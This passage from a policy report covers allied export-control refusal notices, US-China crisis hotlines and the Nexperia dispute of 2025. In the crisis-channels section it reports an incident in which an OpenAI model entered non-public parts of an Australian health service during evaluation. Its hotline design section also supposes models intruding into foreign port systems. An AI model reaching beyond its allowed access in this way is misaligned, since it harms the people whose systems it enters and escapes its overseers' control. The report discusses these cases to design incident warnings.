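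For other dual-use items, members report refusals in batches twice a year. The model contents for these reports include the destination country but not the buyer. In 2002 GAO found that over 75 per cent of Wassenaar's dual-use items were in this less sensitive group. For most items, then, a licensing officer in Seoul might learn that Germany had refused a sale to the United Arab Emirates without learning who the buyer was.

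Wassenaar members may approve a sale that another member has refused, which is called undercutting. If the refusal was in the last three years and the sale is "essentially identical", the approving government must tell all the other members within 60 days. This duty covers only the sensitive items and begins after the approval.

In the other three regimes, a member must consult the government that refused before approving the same sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted this rule for dual-use items in 1992, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), equipment sales count as the same only if the specifications are the same or similar and the consignee is identical, so a buyer might avoid the rule by ordering through a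 new company. The Australia Group's rule also doesn't cover refusals under catch-all controls on unlisted goods.

| Regime | Deadline for reporting a refusal | If another member wants to make the sale | Who handles the paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 60 days for sensitive items, twice a year for the rest | It may approve, then must report sensitive items within 60 days | A secretariat in Vienna |
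| Nuclear Suppliers Group | None in 2002 | It must consult first | Japan's mission in Vienna |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | None in 2002 | It must consult first | France |
| Australia Group | None in 2002 | It must consult first | Australia's foreign ministry |

Consultation does not let one member veto another's export. In December 2000, 32 of the 34 members at a special meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group declared that a planned Russian shipment of reactor fuel to India would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but Russia delivered the fuel the next month.

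### One refused sale under each set of rules

A flow-forming machine presses spinning metal into thin, seamless tubes. Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime all control some of these machines, because the tubes can go into rocket motors or uranium centrifuges. Suppose that on 1 March Germany refuses to let a company sell one to a dealer in Dubai, and the dealer then orders the same model from South Korea.

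Under Wassenaar's rules alone, if the machine was on the Sensitive List, Germany would have until 30 April to report its refusal. South Korea could approve the sale on 10 April without knowing about the refusal, and would then have until 9 June to report the undercut. Germany might learn of the sale 100 days after its own refusal, by which time the machine could already be running. If the machine was not on the Sensitive List, South Korea would not have to report the undercut.

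Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, South Korean officials who found the German notice would have to contact Germany before approving the sale. German officials could explain, for example, that the dealer's supposed customer had no use for such a machine. South Korea could still approve the sale, but it would know what Germany knew. This only works if Germany posts its notice before 10 April, and GAO found that the group had set no deadline for posting notices. American officials usually waited to post theirs until the exporter had appealed or given up.

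The missile regime's rule is slightly stricter. According to the MTCR, members must consult before even "considering" such an export. Its guidelines also treat sales to members and non-members alike, while Wassenaar's notices cover only sales to non-members. Because Russia is a Wassenaar member, another member that refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a Russian company has no duty to report the refusal.

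Wassenaar's rules have a bigger gap for the technologies in dispute today. They require notices only for items on the common lists, but allies now control quantum computers and advanced chips mostly through national lists. EU governments tell one another about license refusals under EU law, but no regime obliges Japan to tell Britain that it has refused an export license for a quantum computer.

### Secretariats and points of contact

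The Wassenaar Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna, where most of its meetings take place. Between the annual plenaries, diplomats called Vienna Points of Contact meet under the chair to pass information between governments and the secretariat. Most members have been able to post refusals on an electronic system since January 2002.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat or general budget, so a few members handle its administration. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the official record, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. France does similar work for the missile regime and holds regular meetings in Paris for embassy staff. Brockmann and Héau note that Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and runs an informal secretariat in its foreign ministry.

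In GAO's 2002 study, notices of refusals were shared much faster electronically than on paper. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic system took two days on average to pass on a refusal, while the missile regime sent out paper copies once a month. When GAO asked the State Department for past notices, officials found the electronic ones in minutes. The paper ones took six months, partly because staff had to search through drawers.

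But faster systems do not help if members report late or not at all. GAO found that Wassenaar members sent only about 36 per cent of their notices on time, though the secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete. Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries accounted for 66 per cent of all 951 notices. The United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals, including some for China and Syria. The State Department said it had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. These figures are old, but the regimes keep their notices confidential, so outsiders have little newer evidence.

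Some members may report no refusals because they export little and receive few applications. Officials also told GAO that Australia, France and Japan sometimes discouraged companies from applying for licences they would probably not get. If a company doesn't apply, its government has no refusal to report, and the buyer can try elsewhere unnoticed.

### How Washington has warned its allies

The regimes' rules cover individual sales. None of the rules described here requires a member to warn the others before it adopts a new national control, even though such a control can affect allies far more than a single refused licence.

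The American chip controls of 7 October 2022 were unilateral when the United States announced them, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Their aim can hardly have surprised Japan and the Netherlands, since Washington had been pressing both to restrict their own exports well before then, as The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* reported. But to prepare its companies, a government needs to know a rule's text and date as well as its aim.

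CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why the United States moved first. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. But Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee the following February that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rule would help their business in China, while American companies expected heavy losses. WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* reports that Willems blamed poor coordination.

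By December 2022, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that Washington had spoken with Japan and the Netherlands about tighter controls (Inquirer Business, *U.S. consulted with Japan, Netherlands on chip curbs to China*, 2022). The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023, almost four months after the American rule. They did not announce it, but an unnamed person told the Associated Press, whose story Fortune carried (2023).

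The talks led to exemptions, mainly for governments that adopted controls of their own. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some sales of two older ASML machines because they contained American parts, but it made an exception for countries that put such machines on their own control lists. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and ASML then applied for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. That December, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, not including South Korea and Taiwan.

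South Korea got a different kind of exemption. Within days of the October 2022 rule, the United States allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories for a year, and in 2023 it made the permission indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that the permission would end on 31 December, and it later moved the companies to yearly approvals. An exemption that the United States can withdraw is worth less to an ally than control over its own licences.

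The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 allies buy AI chips largely without limits, but only ten of the EU's 27 members were among them. The European Commission publicly objected the day the rule was announced.

The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster. It is unclear whether American officials had privately warned Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries the rule singles out. The rule exempts American-owned buyers, so those governments have no obvious way to gain an exemption by adopting similar controls.

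Allies get more warning when Congress acts, because bills are public. The Dutch government has had since April 2026 to lobby against the MATCH Act. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported in late November that the Dutch trade minister planned to raise the act with other EU trade ministers, and that ten Dutch members of parliament wanted the Commission to publicly reject the act's reach over foreign companies. For Washington, a drawback of giving notice is that an ally can use the time to organise opposition.

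### An urgent channel for diversion

The regimes are better at sharing information about general patterns than at stopping a particular shipment. A container of AI servers can travel from Singapore to Malaysia in a day, but Wassenaar members exchange information about front companies, smuggling routes and foreign weapons projects voluntarily and without a deadline, and their licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year.

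An urgent channel would need a named duty officer in each country, with a deputy, whom other members could reach at any hour. The officer should work in the licensing or customs authority, since an embassy would only forward the message. The officer also needs legal power to hold a shipment briefly, because otherwise the goods may leave while ministries discuss who is responsible.

EU law already has a version of this. If goods with a German licence are leaving through Rotterdam, and Dutch officials suspect that Germany lacked relevant information when it granted the licence, they can stop the export and consult Germany. Germany has ten working days to reply, or thirty in exceptional cases. If it confirms the licence or does not reply, the Dutch must release the goods.

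Allies outside the EU could copy the principle with shorter deadlines. The duty officer might hold a suspicious shipment at once and give the government that sent the warning 72 hours to supply evidence. If none arrived, the officer would release the goods. This would protect exporters from vague suspicions, and a government that raised a false alarm could pay the storage costs.

The channel would also have to protect commercial secrets. The first message must include the container number, the item and the suspected user, but it can leave out the price and technical drawings. Members should agree that only licensing and enforcement staff may see the information. According to the WTO, the Australia Group already expects new members to have a notification system that protects commercial confidentiality.

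### Why members hold back

Denial notifications carry a commercial risk even when confidentiality rules apply. From a notification for a sensitive item, dozens of governments learn that a particular buyer wants a particular machine. If another government disagrees with the refusal, its manufacturer may get the order. Under Wassenaar's rules, the government that refused cannot prevent this and may not hear of it until afterwards. A rule that members consult before approving a sale another member has refused reduces the risk, but only if they can tell whether others are following it.

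Members mostly cannot tell when another member has undercut them by approving an export they denied, because members of the nuclear, missile and chemical regimes did not share information on approved licences when GAO studied them. In May 2002 the United States proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group begin to do so, but other members worried about revealing companies' proprietary information. A State Department official told GAO that such reports were unnecessary because members policed themselves. Wassenaar members report approvals for sensitive items, but only as totals every six months, which American officials said were too general to reveal an undercut.

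Notices can also expose intelligence. If Germany writes that a dealer in Dubai is buying for a missile factory, the factory's managers may work out who told the Germans. Officials can be vaguer, but other governments then have less reason to refuse the sale. Rival members of a regime, such as Russia in Wassenaar, also receive the notices. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to coordinate export enforcement in a separate group.

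The main fear with new controls is that a leak will give buyers time to stockpile. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that DeepSeek trained a leading model released in May 2024 on A100 chips reportedly stockpiled before the October 2022 rule. A government can reduce this risk by giving a few allied officials the text in confidence several days ahead. That gives them time to find mistakes and prepare their companies, but not to pass a matching control, which took the Dutch and Japanese governments months.

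## Crisis channels between rival states

An American official can show a Dutch colleague the text of a new export control a few days early and ask her to keep it confidential. Doing the same with a Chinese official is much harder, because the controls usually target Chinese buyers. But China is also the country most likely to retaliate, or to mistake an accident for an attack. Rival governments therefore sometimes set up crisis channels, which are standing lines that let an official in one capital reach the right official in the other at any hour.

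### Four kinds of crisis

The most familiar crisis is a sudden cut in supply, like the one in autumn 2025 that left carmakers short of simple chips. The buyers' government needs to know quickly whether the cut is total or exporters can still get licences.

A seizure or an arrest can also start a crisis. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Vancouver airport because American prosecutors accused her of deceiving a bank about business in Iran. That evening Trump and Xi were negotiating a trade truce over dinner in Buenos Aires. White House officials later said Trump had not known about the arrest. Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians and held them for almost three years.

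A government may also read a new control as preparation for war. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed American permission to pay for oil. Some historians argue that Roosevelt meant to let some sales continue, but his officials released no money, and Japanese leaders, guessing at American intentions from these licensing decisions, concluded that they faced a full embargo. The two countries had deeper reasons to fight, and a hotline might have changed nothing.

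Finally, the technology itself can cause the crisis. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the intrusion was a laboratory accident or an American intelligence operation.

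| Crisis | Who should answer | What the first message needs | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut in supply | The head of export licensing | Items, start date, effect on existing contracts, how to get an exception | One working day |
| Disputed seizure or diversion | A senior customs or enforcement officer, plus a diplomat if anyone is in custody | The cargo or person, the place, the legal basis, the next step | Four hours for the facts, three days for a decision |
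| Control misread as preparation for conflict | The leader's security adviser, with a defence official | Scope, reason, and whether any military movement is connected | One hour |
| Dangerous technical incident | A duty officer with engineers on call | What the system is doing, where, whether it is still running, how to stop it | 15 minutes to acknowledge, one hour for substance |

No agreement sets these reply times, which are rough judgements of how fast each kind of damage spreads. The officials differ between rows because few people could answer questions about more than one. A customs officer can explain why a container is in a warehouse but will not know whether a model is attacking a power station. The leader's office could in theory handle every row, but leaders are sometimes asleep, travelling or unwilling to talk to a rival who has just insulted them.

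### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter, not the red telephone of popular myth. Written messages gave both sides time to think and avoided interpreters' mistakes. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

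The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about twenty messages. The most useful was probably the one Lyndon Johnson sent on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft were flying towards it. Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, which gave Soviet commanders who saw them on radar a reason not to conclude that America was joining the war.

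The first message of that war nearly got no further than the Pentagon, where the American terminal was. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, recalled that the duty officer rang him to ask what to do with a message for the president. Operators had been testing the cable for almost four years, but nobody had arranged a connection to the White House.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April to handle routine notices between officials. Duty officers work around the clock and send notices in fixed formats, so the receiving officer knows what each field means before translating the text. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side announced a long-range missile test at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land. The centres later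 exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the nuclear arms treaty of 2010.

A notice helps only if it reaches the people who will detect the event. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin.

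In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia not to interfere in the coming election. The message arrived promptly, but the channel could not make Russia stop, and Russia's reply was noncommittal.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. The equipment works, but China has often declined to use it in a crisis. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from Bill Clinton. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official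 for Asia, said that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room on the few occasions the Americans had used them.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. China declined, and its defence ministry said five days later that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. The countries' top diplomats had spoken the day before the shooting, so China was choosing which channel to close. The defence chiefs did not talk until April 2024.

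China accepted calls from General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, in October 2020 and January 2021. Milley called his Chinese counterpart to offer reassurance because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. The Pentagon call that China declined in 2023 would instead have meant discussing a Chinese balloon on American terms.

China has also accused the United States of not answering its messages. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that two Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision and knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact. China's foreign ministry then said its officials had emailed several times without a reply. The two governments had never agreed on what distance was unsafe, so each could believe it had acted properly.

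Three differences seem to explain why some lines were used. The Moscow links carried routine traffic, so messages were normal and a missing one was noticeable. They also carried text to a duty officer, who could accept it without a leader having to decide whether talking would look weak. Finally, accepting a notice conceded nothing, whereas Chinese officials have long argued that crisis lines let American ships and aircraft operate near China with less fear of the consequences. If that is Beijing's real reason for not using the lines, better equipment won't help much. The comparison is a little unfair to the US-China lines, because Washington and Moscow had come close to nuclear war before they built theirs.

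### The 2023 exchange on export control enforcement

On 28 August 2023 in Beijing, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, announced an "export control enforcement information exchange", the closest thing to a US-China crisis channel for export controls. Officials at assistant-secretary level held its first meeting there the next day.

Raimondo said the Americans would explain how they enforced their rules, to reduce misunderstanding, but would not negotiate over national security. China's commerce ministry left out the word "enforcement" and described a forum for explaining both countries' control systems, which left room to discuss the rules themselves.

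The two sides could cooperate on enforcement when both gained from it. A week before the visit, the Commerce Department had removed 27 Chinese organisations from its Unverified List, which covers buyers when officials have been unable to check how they use American goods. China had let the inspectors in, and the organisations got easier access to American suppliers.

The exchange did not stop the wider dispute. The United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October, and three days later China announced that exports of graphite, a battery material, would require licences. Reuters had reported in early October that American officials had told Beijing to expect the new rules. The warning made them less of a surprise, but China still had its reasons for objecting.

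The enforcement exchange left little public record after its first meeting, while a separate working group on commercial issues, announced on the same day, met publicly twice in 2024. In 2025 export controls became a subject of the trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The exchange is not among the eight outcomes China published after the September 2026 summit, and it appears to have lapsed without either government announcing its end.

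### The AI incident channel of September 2026

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. On 20 September 2026, after meeting He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

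Trump and Xi agreed to a channel that week in Washington, and each government then published its own description. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

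| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

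According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese summary uses "AI" throughout and does not mention such an agreement. The wording matters because the channel has no definition of what it covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that the model involved did not qualify. "AI incidents" is too broad, since it could include a fault in a robot vacuum cleaner.

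Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the aim as preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase seems to describe criminals using a chatbot more than a model escaping from a laboratory. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

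Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each country would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list those topics.

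Bessent's wording had also changed. In September the test was an incident's effect on national security, and in November it was whether a country's own model was involved. An attack on a bank in Shanghai by a Chinese criminal using an American model might meet either test or neither, depending on who decides what counts as "serious".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) had reported in October that officials hoped to have an AI agreement ready for the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The report gave no terms for the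 guardrails, so it is weak evidence that the leaders settled anything about the channel.

By early December neither government appears to have published an account of the November dialogue or rules for the channel. The public knows the channel's general purpose and Bessent's phrase about serious incidents, but not what makes an incident serious, who staffs the line, when it opens or whether the other side must reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the contents of a notice are unclear. The governments may have agreed on some of this privately. Secrecy would be reasonable for contact details but less reasonable for the definition of a serious incident, because companies have to know what to report.

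### What the other new bodies cover

None of the other bodies that the leaders created or promised in 2026 handles export controls. The Board of Trade deals with tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive, and is working on lower tariffs for $30 billion of such goods in each direction. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on farm trade was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Board of Investment handles market access and how each country treats the other's companies.

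The military memorandum is for crises between the two armed forces, such as a collision at sea. In September the militaries agreed only to conclude it "as soon as possible", so it can't be counted as a working line.

These arrangements do not cover export controls. There is a board for trade in goods such as soybeans and a promised channel for emergencies involving a runaway AI model, but a sudden ban on a mineral or a chipmaking tool would go to Bessent and He Lifeng, who are also the negotiators with the most reason to bargain over it. A dedicated channel may be needed soon, because the trade truce, which includes suspended export restrictions on both sides, runs only until 10 January 2027. *APEC live* (2026) described the truce after the Shenzhen meeting as still "in flux".

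### A workable design

The two governments could run two desks on one secure system, one for technical incidents and the other for supply cuts and seizures. Staff at either desk who feared imminent conflict would directly contact the leaders' security advisers and use the defence line.

**Triggers.** Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country answers four questions about an outbreak, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. An AI channel could work in the same way:

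- Has a system acted outside its operator's control, or has someone stolen it?
- Have the effects reached the other country, or could they?
- Are hospitals, power, finance, weapons or other vital systems involved?
- Could the other side mistake the event for a deliberate attack?

If two answers were yes, the desk would have to send a message within an hour. A Chinese version of the OpenAI incident would qualify immediately. Occasional notices about minor incidents like this one, which harmed nobody, would give the operators practice, even if the bar may seem low. If there were too many, the desks could send the harmless ones in a weekly batch.

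The trigger for a notice should be simpler for export controls. A government would send one whenever it stops exports that were lawful the day before, or detains a cargo or employee of the other country in an export control case. It would send the notice when the measure takes effect, so the buyer gains no time to stockpile.

The State Department's risk reduction centre already has a 24-hour desk and could host the American end of the channel, with AI testers and licensing officials on call. China would need an equivalent desk whose officers have the authority to acknowledge a message without asking their superiors. This authority matters more than equipment, because the long silences of 1999 and 2001 probably came from officials waiting for instructions from the top.

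Both desks also depend on companies reporting accidents to their own governments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A government can't warn others about an accident it hasn't heard of, so a one-hour rule between governments needs a matching duty on developers.

AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so the first message should be written and carry a digital signature. For the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, each country produced the keys for encoding its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to reveal its best ciphers. The same method would work today. The desks at each end also need a second route in case the first fails, and equipment separate from ordinary government networks, because an intruding AI model might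 already be inside those networks.

If a model under test at an American laboratory got into the scheduling computers of a Chinese port, the first notice could follow a template with eight fields: the time, the type of event, the systems affected, whether the activity is continuing, the network addresses it comes from, what the sender has done to stop it, what the receiver should do, and when the next update will come. The sender must be able to enter "unknown" in any field. Otherwise it may delay the notice until it understands the incident, and the port's engineers may spend the first hours blocking the wrong traffic.

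The receiver should also have fixed replies, which could confirm receipt, ask a question, or report that it sees no such activity. It should have to confirm receipt within 15 minutes, without being required to accept the sender's explanation.

Operators should exchange a test message every day. A few times a year, without notice, they should also send a mock incident all the way to the port manager or the licensing chief. Testing only the cable is not enough, as McNamara's missing connection and the Norwegian rocket both show.

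A government will hesitate to send a warning that the other side could quote in a lawsuit or use to justify new sanctions. The agreement should therefore state that a warning admits no fault, and that the receiver may not use the message to list a company, refuse a licence or bring a case. The receiver could still act on what it finds in its own computers. If the rule protected the incident itself as well as the message, a government could attack a port, send a warning and claim immunity. The protection should also lapse if the sender knowingly lied or waited past the deadline.

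This rule would remove the most obvious penalty for honesty, but it would be imperfect. Officials cannot forget what they have read, and investigators will learn from a warning where to look.

### Lies, silence and exposed weaknesses

Rivals can lie on a crisis line. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter had other sources of information and did not believe him. A crisis line is most dangerous to a government that cannot check what it hears, which is a reason to ask for network addresses and cargo numbers instead of assurances.

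Stalling is a greater risk in a supply crisis. A government could answer every question politely for six weeks while the other side's factories run out of parts. The channel should therefore never suspend either side's right to respond. If the licensing chief has not explained the scope of a ban within a day, the buyer's government should assume the worst and act accordingly.

The problem of silence is subtler, because a better channel makes it worse. Let *a* be the chance that a given intrusion is an attack, before any message arrives, and *w* the share of accidents about which the other side sends a warning. If attackers never send one, the chance of an attack after silence is

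a ÷ (a + (1 − a)(1 − w))

Suppose *a*, the initial chance of an attack, is one half. Silence raises that chance to 56 per cent if the other side warns about a fifth of its accidents, and to 83 per cent if it warns about four-fifths. A government that has come to rely on warnings could therefore treat one missed message as near-proof of hostility, when perhaps a company had not noticed its own accident. To prevent this, the receiver should have to ask before it draws a conclusion. "Is this yours?" should be a standard message, and "We are checking" should be a permitted answer that starts a one-hour clock.

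EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for which incidents deserve notice and how to respond to them. One country could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack even with the line open. His criticism applies to the channel as announced, and the governments could address much of it by publishing criteria for notice and a list of responses.

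The hardest objection to answer is that a warning can expose the sender's own weaknesses. A government that warns a rival that a model has broken into a port through an unknown software flaw reveals the flaw, the model's abilities and the laboratory's poor security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. The eight fields above mostly do this, since they describe what is happening and how to block it. But if the port cannot protect itself without knowing the flaw, the sender has to choose between keeping the flaw secret and helping to protect the port, and some governments will keep it secret.

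The balance of power also affects what each side expects to reveal. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. But the country with the most powerful models probably also has the most serious accidents to report, so the duty to warn might fall more heavily on the Americans.

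### Whether the line should outlast the talks

The channel should stay open when other talks stop, because that is when officials have the fewest other ways to correct a mistake. The Washington-Moscow link, for example, stayed open after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries set up a new line to avoid accidental clashes. They tested it daily but by that November had used it only once for a real message.

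China has usually taken the other view. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, along with cooperation on climate and crime. Suspending a dialogue lets a government show anger with little harm to itself, so a government that promises never to do so gives up a useful signal. Beijing can still suspend negotiations to send that signal, but if it also stops acknowledging accident warnings, Chinese hospitals and ports lose as much as American ones.

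The September agreement makes the channel easy to cut. Both governments announced the channel together with the AI dialogue, and China listed the two as a single outcome, so a quarrel that stops the dialogue could also stop the channel. The two governments should give the channel its own staff and a separate document, which should state that sanctions, new controls and cancelled summits do not affect it. Keeping chip controls out of the incident desk's work would also help, because the two countries are most likely to quarrel about those controls.

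No clause can force a duty officer in Beijing or Washington to answer the hotline, but a daily test would reveal a refusal before anyone needed the line. Much currently depends on the good relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

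## One case that tested all three: the subsidiary rule, Nexperia and rare earths

Within one week in autumn 2025, the United States, the Netherlands and China each restricted the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, and before the end of October a shortage of its chips was stopping car factories. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each, and a car needs hundreds of them. The company grew out of Philips and is based in Nijmegen, but the Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia stayed off the list because it was a legally separate company.

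### Seven weeks in autumn 2025

On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), applied Entity List restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS explained that listed companies could set up subsidiaries to get round a listing, and that its officials then had to add each one to the list separately. A temporary licence let some sales to unlisted subsidiaries continue until 28 November.

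The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to give himself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. No minister had invoked the act before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The order barred the company for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes. Karremans told parliament that he had serious indications of wrongdoing by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he wrote that Zhang had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned.

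On 1 October several Nexperia directors took similar complaints to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. The court suspended Zhang the same day and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese sites and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Sterling and Meijer report for Reuters that Nexperia's European arm makes the wafers and its Chinese arm cuts them, then packages and distributes the chips. About 70 per cent of the European output went through China, so the ban cut off most of the company's finished chips.

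China expanded its export controls much further on 9 October. Since April it had controlled exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It now added five more, along with some industrial diamonds and battery technology, and extended its controls to certain goods made abroad. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

In late October Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to its packaging plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. Honda halted production at a factory in Celaya, Mexico, and in November estimated that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles in North America and 150 billion yen in profit because of the chip shortage.

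Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for about the same period. In early November China began to exempt Nexperia chips meant for civilian use, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

### The truce a year later

All the suspended measures are still on hold. In September 2026, Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce and said the two sides were exploring a "bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China's October rare-earth controls are suspended until the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until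 January* (2026), while those of April 2025 remain in force.

China also extended several older concessions. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China will keep its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities suspended for two months from 10 November, though exporters must still apply for licences. China's near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

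Companies therefore face two deadlines in January, after which the restrictions return unless officials act again. BIS received 29 comments on the subsidiary rule but states in both suspension notices that it has not yet considered them. The text that could return in January, after fourteen months, is the same one that caused the trouble in 2025.

### Half of a company, a thousandth of a magnet

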